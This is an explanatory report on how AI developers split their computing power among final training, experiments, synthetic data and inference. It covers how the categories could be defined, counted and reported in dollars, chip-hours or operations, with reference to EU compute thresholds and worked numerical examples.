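# Reporting how AI developers split compute across final training, experiments, synthetic data and inference

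## How AI developers use computing power, and why the split matters

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, own or rent very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" means the work those chips do, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money. Some of it goes into the training run that produces a named model. The rest goes into trying out ideas, making training material, running models for the company's own staff, and answering customers. A developer's compute split is the division of its compute among these uses over a stated period, such as a quarter. Few developers publish theirs. A government that received these figures regularly might be able to tell whether AI progress was coming to depend more on better methods than on more hardware.

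### From first trial to finished product

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak, and analysts usually convert other chips into H100 equivalents. Developers use compute for training and inference. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the chips repeatedly compute a prediction, compare it with the actual continuation and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. During inference, the chips compute outputs without changing the parameters.

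Commercial developers keep most of a model's development history private, so the best-documented example is a smaller one, Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in developing the models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the measured chip time.

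Developers begin with small trials because they can't choose a model's design, mixture of training text and many settings by reasoning alone. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to how it built a small model, gives the example of scientific papers, which can make a small model worse even though they look like ideal training text. So teams train many small models, change one thing at a time and keep what helps. In the largest trials used to choose Olmo 3's training text, models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The number of operations rises roughly with parameters times tokens, so each of these trials took less than a thousandth of the computation of the final 32-billion-parameter run.

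The small models used in trials answer hard maths questions no better than chance, so two mixtures of training text can look equally bad even when one is better. Scaling tests address this by finding measures that already change at small scale. Ettinger and colleagues scored 25 small models from an earlier Olmo generation and 70 models from other developers. They chose to measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which can improve well before the model starts getting answers right.

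Developers use other chips to generate synthetic training data. Existing models produce worked solutions, sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, and newer models learn from them. Olmo 3's developers did this on a separate machine, the Frontier supercomputer, where they also tested questions intended for later training and discarded those that were too easy for the model.

Pretraining comes next, the long run in which the model is trained on most of its text. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage, over about nine and a half days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens a second per chip and about 41% utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieved), processing that many tokens took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Shorter stages followed, first on selected maths, code and general-knowledge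 material and then on long documents.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. It learns from example answers, then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well. Most of the chip time there goes to inference. For the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues measured 68,500 chip-hours spent generating attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Updating the parameters took 27,400 chip-hours, and those chips were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts. Until recently, reinforcement learning accounted for little of the compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports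 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

Developers also use the chips to test the model between training stages. After a 36-hour round of training on example answers, the Olmo team spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming candidate models.

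The Allen Institute then released Olmo 3 for anyone to download. When a company finishes a model, both its staff and its customers run it. Staff increasingly use it as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use in mid-August 2026 at more than $600 a day at customer prices. OpenAI also serves around a billion people, and the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), attributes roughly half of the company's 2025 compute to serving them.

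The split sorts compute by purpose, whereas "training" and "inference" describe what a chip is doing. When a model generates attempts for its own reinforcement learning, the chips perform inference, but the compute counts toward the final training run. The same operations count as external inference when they serve a paying customer.

| Category | What it covers | Chip time for Olmo 3, from Morrison and colleagues |
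|---|---|---|
| Final training run | All training, reinforcement learning included, that directly produces a model put into use | 1.49 million H100-hours |
| Experiment compute | Trial runs, tests of ideas, failed runs, models that nobody ever uses | 6.85 million H100-hours |
| Synthetic data generation | Running models to make material on which other models train | 4.87 million hours on AMD chips (not comparable with H100-hours) |
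| Internal inference | Running finished models for the developer's own staff and automated agents | No figure |
| External inference | Running models for customers and the public | No figure |

Everything except external inference counts as R&D compute. Final training runs account for less than half of it for Olmo 3, as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu (2026) examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. People can disagree about which of the five categories some work, such as evaluation, belongs in.

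### Effective compute and software-led progress

More compute generally makes a better model. So do better methods, and a simple identity puts both on one scale:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform in training. A is software efficiency, the number of operations that methods from a chosen reference year need to reach a given capability, divided by the number today's methods need. E is effective compute, the number of operations the reference year's methods would have needed to reach the same capability as today's training run.

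Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 units of compute in the reference year, so C = 100, A = 1 and E = 100. A year later it uses 100 units again, but cleaner data has halved the compute needed for a given result, and a better training procedure has halved it again. Now A = 2 × 2 = 4 and E = 400. A rival that keeps the old methods reaches the same E by using 400 units. The two models should be about equally capable, but an inspector who counts operations would notice a change only at the rival.

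Neither C nor A corresponds neatly to what a developer buys. C can rise on a flat budget because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. A can rise without the developer discovering anything itself, because it can copy a competitor's methods or train on the outputs of a competitor's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively credits training on those outputs with several-fold savings.

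Progress is software-led when most of the growth in E comes from A. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give the natural way to apportion credit: software's share is the logarithm of the growth in A divided by the logarithm of the growth in E. The growth of C is fairly well known. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The growth of A is another matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) arrives at about 2.1-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an earlier and widely used estimate of threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched an older one on less compute and gets a median of tenfold, from so few cases that its authors call the method quite unreliable. The range in *The Closing Window* (2026),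 a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, runs up to sixtyfold. Setting each against fivefold growth in C gives very different pictures:

| Growth in A per year | Growth in E per year | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 10.5× | 32% |
| 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 59% |
| 60× | 300× | 72% |

This arithmetic is rough because the estimates cover different years and do not all measure the same kind of efficiency. Still, the range includes the halfway line, so the published estimates of A cannot by themselves establish whether software already drives most progress. Other evidence suggests that hardware contributes more, at least for the most capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, far more than its estimates of software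 gains. Software mattered much more for small, efficient models.

The identity also wrongly treats C and A as independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces 88% of the efficiency gains it models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a rebalancing of model size against the amount of training text. If C stopped growing, A might grow more slowly too, so a fourfold gain on flat compute may be much harder to achieve than the identity implies.

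### What a training threshold leaves out

Governments began regulating compute because chips are countable and hard to hide, only a few firms make them, and a government can deny them to a buyer. The size of a training run also indicates roughly what sort of model to expect, as long as capability follows training compute. Regulators therefore use training compute thresholds, which are numbers of operations above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, about nine times the size of the Olmo 3 run described above.

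As A grows, developers can train equally capable models with less compute and so stay below the threshold. If methods become four times as efficient, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ and is no longer covered. *The Closing Window* argues that the regulator must then lower the threshold. Each reduction brings in smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Eventually, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and rules based on compute would probably be unworkable by then. Developers can also stay below the threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it for a short further round. This typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

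The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold, as Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. But the office needs some way of knowing when to change it, and cannot learn this from the threshold itself. Laws differ over what counts as training, but a rule on final training compute covers essentially the first row of the table of five categories. For their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to something other than training released models, rising to 70% in 2027 and 2028. Although these shares are assumed rather than measured, they give an idea of how much activity may lie outside the rule.

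Most criticism of this blind spot concerns inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute, although a model can make up for less training by working longer on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that samples and reasons at length. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute instead. This measure would better describe what a given model can do in use, but it would still leave out the experiments that produce new methods.

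Those experiments are why the rest of the split might be informative. Researchers have to test an idea before they can rely on it, and tests need chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that algorithmic progress, which threatens to weaken controls on compute, itself depends on access to compute. Research by AI agents also needs chips, for internal inference. If a developer's progress were coming increasingly from software, its compute use for experiments and internal inference might therefore grow while its final training runs stayed level, possibly before the resulting model came out. A government that could see those categories might get a warning that the threshold cannot give.

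Any warning might be short, because a better training algorithm can go straight into the next pretraining run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the search for such algorithms may be among the earlier kinds of intellectual work that AI automates. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself.

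However, the split doesn't measure how much progress the research produces. While building its model, Hugging Face restarted a training run after 1 trillion tokens. The discarded work counts as experiment compute, and someone reading a report couldn't tell it apart from the same number of chip-hours spent finding a method that halves the cost of training. Developers may also run more experiments just because they have more chips. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company cautions that its available compute had also grown significantly.

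## Drawing the lines between the categories

A single job can belong in two of the five categories. For instance, Hugging Face's discarded run was final training when it began, but became an experiment once the team started again. A reporting rule has to specify how to classify such jobs, because developers that classify them differently will report different splits even for identical work.

The choice of rule used to matter less. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A developer could count only pretraining and still get roughly the right total. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, called its teacher.

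### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in a year. Pretraining takes 10 units. Reinforcement learning takes 8, with 6 for generating attempts and 2 for updating the model's weights. Synthetic data takes 12 units and experiments take 30. The staff's AI agents use 10, including 4 for writing experiments and analysing the results. Serving customers takes the remaining 30.

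How much of this is final training? There are at least three reasonable answers:

| Activity | Weight updates only | The whole run | The run plus its synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | – | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic data generation | – | – | 12 |
| **Final training** | **12** | **18** | **30** |

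The 12 units cover all the computation that changed the model's weights. A competitor repeating the run would need 18, because reinforcement learning requires the attempts. Without access to the synthetic data, it would need 30.

The definition also affects the trend, so it matters even to a government mainly interested in change, and even if each developer keeps to one definition. Suppose reinforcement learning doubles to 16 units the next year, with 12 of them used for attempts, and everything else stays the same. Final training then grows by 17% if only weight updates count, by 44% if the whole run counts, and by 27% if both the run and the synthetic data count.

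### Purpose, outcome and operation

One way to classify a job is by its purpose at launch. The person who submits the job labels it with that purpose, and the cluster's scheduling software records the label in its job log. This takes little work, and the figures are ready as soon as the quarter ends. It also fits how developers plan. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run starts, since they have to allocate the chips in advance.

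Classifying a job by its purpose is hard when the purpose changes or when the job has two from the start. For example, a team may train a new design at full size and plan to release the model if it turns out well. The team can't say whether the run is an experiment or final training until it sees the result. Because the label depends on the developer's stated intent, a developer can also misclassify a job deliberately.

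Developers can avoid relying on intentions by classifying compute by outcome, starting from each model they have put into use and tracing which jobs contributed to it. Outsiders can do a rough version of this. Denain and Wu estimated how much R&D spending went on final runs by matching each company's spending over a period to the models it released one quarter later.

Outcomes arrive late, so the developer has to keep revising old figures. A report due in April, for example, cannot include a release decision made in June. Commercial disappointments also change the category totals. If the developer in the example decides at the last minute not to release its model, final training falls from 18 units to 0 and experiments rise from 30 to 48. This would look like a dramatic turn towards research, even though the only change was that the model wasn't good enough to sell.

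Another option is to ignore purpose and outcome and classify compute by whether the chips are training a model or running one. In principle an engineer can determine this from the computation itself, but it reveals little about what the work is for. At least 58 of the 100 units in the example are inference, and they include the attempts used to train the new model, the synthetic data, the staff's agents and all customer use. Training includes both the final run and the smallest experiment.

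Measuring how much compute goes to each category is also difficult. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, points out that the usual utilisation figure can't separate two jobs on one chip, such as training one model and answering questions with another.

The most workable rule is probably for developers to record the purpose at launch, use it for the first report, and issue a correction at a fixed date, perhaps a year later, once they know the outcome. Publishing the correction next to the original figure would let readers see how much the figure changed because plans changed. The kind of operation is still useful for subdividing a category, as with the 6 and 2 units of reinforcement learning.

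### Existing rules for training compute

The existing counting rules are meant for comparing the compute behind one model with a training compute threshold, not for dividing a developer's compute into categories. Until the Commission published its guidelines, the only public rules seem to have come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out recomputation, where chips calculate an intermediate result a second time to avoid storing it. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer needs to report only the best one in a fixed period, such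 as six months.

The brief mentions neither reinforcement learning nor synthetic data. It also allows two calculation methods that could give different answers in the example. A formula based on the model's size and the amount of training text would give close to 12, because it wouldn't normally include the attempts. Multiplying chip-days by chip speed would give about 18 if the same cluster generated the attempts.

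The Commission's guidelines are much more explicit. They set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. For models that may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for pretraining, later training and generating synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Developers needn't count compute used to run evaluations, train teacher models, or train the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out compute that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

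The guidelines use a second, narrower definition of training compute for other general-purpose models, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. In the example, that might mean 12 or 18, depending on how direct the contribution has to be.

Erben and colleagues propose that a computation counts as training if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply this test to AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while learning from the move took only about 10¹¹. Counting only parameter updates would therefore miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that was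 learning at the time.

Synthetic data usually fails the same test, since a developer can store it and train quite different models on it. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list it among the things to count. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. The attempts in the example account for 6 units out of 18, which is too much for this exemption.

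| Rule | Attempts in reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Final training in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 12, 18 or 30 |
| European Commission, models with systemic risk | Counted | Counted unless public | 30, or 18 if the data is public |
| Erben and colleagues | Counted | Not counted if reusable | 18 |

The permitted error margins are too small to cover these differences. With a 30% margin, a reported figure of 30 covers 21 to 39, which excludes both 12 and 18.

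A government also could not get a compute split by adding up the figures for individual models. Suppose a developer trains three models on the same synthetic data, which took 12 units of compute to generate. Under the Commission's rule, each model's total includes those 12 units, so adding the three totals counts 36 units when only 12 were used. Base models create the same problem. When a company had released both a base model and a further-trained version, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training only once.

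Recomputation causes the opposite error. It adds nothing to a model's capabilities, which is a good reason to exclude it from a threshold, but it still uses the developer's chips. Unlike a threshold, a split therefore has to count every unit of compute once, and its categories have to add up to the developer's total.

### Runs that change status

Developers sometimes keep the weights from a successful trial run and continue training from them. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a model reuses, so the trial becomes part of the final run. The same rule seems right for reporting a compute split, as long as the developer subtracts the trial's compute from experiments.

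Developers often keep only part of a training run. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute to train a model and then continues it in two branches, using 4 units on each with a different mixture of text. If it keeps one branch, the final run took 10 units and the discarded branch was a 4-unit experiment. But developers also merge branches by averaging their weights, in which case both contributed to the final model and the run took 14 units.

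There is more disagreement about how to count compute when a developer combines models that were separate from the start. If ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, are combined into one larger model, the Commission's guidelines would include the compute behind all ten, or 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, or 10²⁵, because they doubt that combining models adds much capability. The case for counting all ten is clearer when reporting a compute split, because the chips performed 10²⁶ operations and all of them went into a model that the developer put into use.

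Large abandoned runs are probably the most misleading case. Existing rules exclude them from the compute behind a released model, and a split by outcome counts them as experiments. But a developer that tries to train a much bigger model is relying on more hardware. Recording the failed attempt as research would wrongly suggest that the developer had shifted towards better methods. A separate line for large abandoned runs would prevent this. It would need a definition of "large", such as a tenth of the developer's biggest final run, and a rule for models that a company shelves and revives a year later.

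Continuous updating makes it hard to say what counts as one model. Under the Commission's approach, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, and all of the developer's later work on it, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Erben and colleagues observe that continuous training makes the idea of a separate training run increasingly ambiguous.

This is less of a problem for a quarterly split, which depends only on what the chips did in that quarter. The difficulty is deciding which updates the developer "put into use". A company might test five candidate updates, each on 1% of its customers, and keep one. Strictly speaking, it put all five into use. A rule could require a minimum share of traffic or a minimum time in service before an update counts as final training.

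A developer would also need to know when an update is big enough to count as a new final run. The EU has faced a similar question about companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. A fixed ratio like this is arbitrary, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

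### Training material and teachers

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easy to confuse because both involve running a model and training on the output. If a developer saves an attempt from reinforcement learning and trains a later model on it, the compute for generating the attempt still belongs to the original run, so the developer should add only the compute for the new training.

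Developers never train on much of the synthetic data they generate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the 10. However, the guidelines exempt failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. If 5 of the 12 units in the example went on a set of maths problems that turned out to be useless, the total would fall from 30 to 25.

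It isn't always clear which of these two provisions applies. If a team generates ten sets of problems and keeps one, the other nine could equally count as part of sampling or as failed experiments. Erben and colleagues give the variable rate of rejection as one reason to leave out synthetic data altogether. Two developers may end up with similar training examples after very different amounts of computation if one keeps the best of 10 answers and the other keeps the best of 100.

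If synthetic data has its own category, the developer can put all large-scale generation there, whether the data was used or discarded, and doesn't have to decide how much of that compute to count toward the final run. Small tests of a generation method would still count as experiments.

A separate category for synthetic data generation doesn't help when a developer buys its synthetic data. The data was generated on the seller's chips, so the buyer could report zero compute in that category even though it trains in the same way as a rival that makes its own. Erben and colleagues argue that a counting rule shouldn't create artificial distinctions between the two. A report limited to a developer's own compute creates such a distinction unless the developer also lists large purchases of synthetic data.

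Teacher models are even harder to classify. Suppose 15 of the 30 units under experiments had gone to training a large model that no customer or employee ever used, and that served only to teach the smaller model the company released. Classifying compute by outcome would move those 15 units to final training, raising it from 18 to 33, because the teacher contributed to a model in use. The Commission's guidelines exempt the training of teachers, whereas Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to run a teacher that is already trained.

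People also interpret the Commission's text in different ways. A law firm's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), says that the compute of a distilled version includes both the original model's compute and the distillation's. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for teacher models, although the guidelines do treat a developer's later versions of a model as the same model.

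If the teacher's 15 units stay under experiments, a developer that switches from training its products directly to distilling them will appear to have cut final training and expanded research. Reporting teachers on a separate line would be better.

### Tests, agents, customers and idle chips

Safety tests mostly consist of running a nearly finished model on difficult or malicious requests. They could reasonably count as experiments, internal inference or part of the final run. The Commission exempts "purely diagnostic" work such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But a developer often trains the model on the requests it handled badly, and then the testing is no longer purely diagnostic.

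One could also exclude safety training, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues advise against this, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and it's often hard to separate the two effects. When compute is reported as a split, the main danger is that a developer that tests thoroughly will seem to be doing more research than a careless one. Reporting evaluation on a separate line would address that too.

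An agent working for staff uses compute itself when it writes code and reads results, and it may launch jobs that use much more. Those jobs are experiments whether a person or an agent launches them. The agent's own 4 units could be counted as internal inference, because staff are running a finished model, or as experiment compute, because the experiments wouldn't exist without the agent. The first option gives 30 units for experiments and 10 for internal inference, and the second gives 34 and 6. The first is easier to apply because it classifies compute by operation and user, so the developer doesn't have to work out what each agent was doing.

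Agents also create a gap in the Commission's guidelines. The exemption for research covers compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans. If an agent designs an experiment, interprets the results and changes the training method without any person learning much, the exemption doesn't apply on a literal reading. The compute then falls under the general rule, which counts everything that contributes to capabilities. The model's training compute would rise from 30 units to 64, because it would include all 30 units of experiments and the agents' 4 units. The Commission presumably didn't intend this. Its exemptions are only examples, and the guidelines allow for changes to the list as technology evolves. But a rule about human learning will settle fewer cases as AI does more of the research.

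A developer may also train a new model on customer conversations months after they took place. Suppose conversations that took 3 of the customers' 30 units end up in the training data. A literal reading of the Commission's rule might count those 3 units as synthetic data, because they were used to generate private data with a model. For a split, it makes more sense to leave them under external inference, because the developer would have answered the customers anyway. Only the later filtering and training are extra work. Free services that exist mainly to collect data might need an exception, but that would bring back the difficulties of judging purpose.

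Idle chips may be waiting for a job, recovering from a fault or standing by in case customer demand rises. Denain and Wu note that research involves more waiting, failed jobs and debugging than final training runs, which developers organise to keep the chips busy. If the 30 units for experiments measure reserved time, and the chips were idle for a third of it, experiments used 30 units counting idle time and 20 without it.

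The simplest solution is to count idle time toward the job that reserved the chips. The Olmo 3 chips that waited for reinforcement learning attempts were unavailable for anything else, so the wait was part of the compute used by that run. The same goes for work that a developer has to repeat after a hardware fault. Chips that no job has reserved should go on a separate line. Otherwise, a company could spread them over its categories however it liked.

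### What developers could report consistently

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which several developers classify the same set of jobs, so any judgement about how consistently they would do it is partly a guess. The existing rules give little reason for optimism about the finer categories. The Commission and the outside experts who advised its research centre interpreted the same law and reached opposite conclusions on synthetic data.

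Some lines are much easier to draw than others. Developers could probably agree on how to classify large pretraining runs, which take weeks and need advance planning. Reinforcement learning should also be manageable if the rule includes the model's attempts. Synthetic data is less certain, mainly because of failed datasets and teacher models. The line between experiments and internal inference looks weakest because agents increasingly work on both sides of it. That is a problem because growth in those two categories is what might reveal software-led progress.

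Coarser categories avoid many of the disagreements. The most robust figure is the developer's total compute. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on the role of cloud companies in regulation, points out that a total is useful even if nobody classifies the jobs, because it gives an upper limit on the compute any single job used. In the example, no training run can have used more than 100 units, but the total doesn't show how the developer split those units between categories.

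The next most reliable division is between external inference and everything else, which gives 30 and 70 units in the example. It stays the same under all three definitions of final training, and however teacher models, abandoned runs and staff agents are classified. The treatment of customer conversations, updates on trial with customers and spare capacity could change it somewhat. Analysts already use this division when they lack detail. Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI distinguished "training" from "research" spending in 2024, so it combined them as R&D.

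A division into three would be more informative:

- **Making models:** final training and synthetic data, 30 units.
- **Research and internal use:** experiments and internal inference, 40 units.
- **Serving customers:** external inference, 30 units.

In a coarse report, it no longer matters whether the synthetic data belongs to the final run, or whether the agents' 4 units are experiments. But teachers, tests and abandoned runs can still count as either making models or research. In the example, moving a 15-unit teacher from research to making models would reduce research from 40 units to 25 and raise making models from 30 to 45. Large items of this kind therefore still need their own lines.

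The three groups also hide changes that a government might want to see. A laboratory that replaced 20 units of experiments with 20 units of agent work would still report 40 units of research and internal use. Developers could publish the total for each group along with the disputed parts: reinforcement learning attempts, synthetic data, teacher models, evaluation, abandoned large runs and, where they can measure it, agents' work on experiments. A reader could then calculate final training as 12, 18 or 30 units, depending on the definition, and apply the same definition to every company.

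## Measuring the split in dollars, chip-hours or operations

The 100 units in the worked example could stand for dollars, chip-hours or operations. After sorting its jobs into categories, a developer still has to pick one of these units, and different choices can give quite different splits for the same year of work.

### Converting between the units

Denain and Wu used a formula that links all three:

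cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second in the number format the job uses. Utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the terms before the price give the job's chip-hours.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives every input except the price. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

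The run used Nvidia GB300 chips, with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Utilisation averaged 18% while the job was running, but only 77% of the time went on steps that were kept in the finished model. The rest went on crashes, restarts and repeated work. Overall utilisation was 0.18 × 0.77, or about 14%, and the formula gives 3.0 million chip-hours. Using 6,144 chips for 20.2 days also comes to 3.0 million. Without the adjustment for lost time, the estimate would have been 2.3 million.

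The price is much less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour in late November 2026 for the B300, a closely related chip, which would make the run cost about $32 million. Surveys from August 2025, cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), put long-term rental of a GB300 at $3.96 an hour, which would make the same run cost $12 million.

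### Money

Companies already keep accounts in money, which also allows different chips to be compared on one scale. But what a developer pays depends heavily on when it signed the contract. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were still renewing at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and large AI developers often commit for four or five years. Measures of the price on a given day also differ. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53.

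The split in dollars can differ from the split in chip-hours when different uses run on contracts with different prices. Suppose a developer spends a million chip-hours on a final run, using new chips at $11 an hour, and another million on experiments, using old H100s at $2. Final training accounts for half of the chip-hours but 85% of the spending. If the H100 contract then expires and their price rises to $3, spending on experiments rises by half even though the experiments haven't changed.

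Developers that own their chips pay no rent, so they spread the purchase price over the chips' useful life, which accountants call amortisation. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) charged each training run for the value its chips lost during the run. They assumed that a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year, because newer chips offer more for the money. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, this came to $40 million including electricity, whereas buying the hardware would have cost $800 million.

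Under Cottier and colleagues' method, an hour of chip time costs 0.32 × the chip's value ÷ 8,760, the number of hours in a year. If a chip and its share of the servers and network are worth $50,000, an hour costs $1.84. Spreading the $50,000 evenly over six years gives only $0.95. Companies do use six-year schedules, and SemiAnalysis reports that financial analysts criticised them for it until rents on old chips went up. Cottier and colleagues also found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as large, on average, as amortised ones. A developer that moved its experiments from rented chips to its own could therefore seem to have halved its spending on them.

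A government could avoid these differences by valuing every chip-hour at a published market price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly price indexes for three Nvidia chips that might be suitable. But the dollar figures would just be chip-hours multiplied by published prices, and they would still rise and fall with the rental market.

### Chip-hours

A developer can measure the split in chip-hours without assuming anything about prices or what the chips were calculating. The job log already contains the chip-hours, including idle time on reserved chips.

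There are still some choices about what to count. Reflection AI assigns its main jobs 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and keeps the other eight as spares, which run less urgent work until they are needed. Counting whole racks would overstate the main job's compute by an eighth and leave out the smaller jobs. Other work had the cluster for 1.7 of the 21.9 days that Beam's pretraining lasted, and those 250,000 chip-hours should be counted toward that work.

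The main weakness of chip-hours is that chips differ in speed. Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds when computing with 8-bit numbers. On this measure, Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66. If a developer replaced each of its H100s with a GB200, its chip-hours would stay level while its computing capacity rose to about two and a half times its previous level. A government looking only at chip-hours might attribute the improvement in the developer's next model to software.

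Converting to H100 equivalents fixes the worst of this, but peak speed is only a rough guide to what a chip can do:

- **Memory and connections.** Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for this reason.
- **Number format.** The GB200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no dedicated circuits for. With each chip using its fastest format, a GB200 is worth about five H100s rather than two and a half.
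- **Type of work.** SemiAnalysis reports that some large models run best for customers on the newest Nvidia systems, while training can be better value on H100s. A single conversion rate can then be fair to one category and unfair to another.

Comparisons are harder still for chips that companies design for their own data centres. Google had never sold its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) when Cottier and colleagues wrote, so they had no purchase price to amortise. They estimated that a fourth-generation TPU cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable chip would have cost about $12,100 on the open market, then settled on a figure in between. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a newer TPU costs 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar peak speed, even before allowing for the cloud company's profit. Measuring in dollars therefore makes Google's compute look small next to that of a developer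 renting Nvidia chips.

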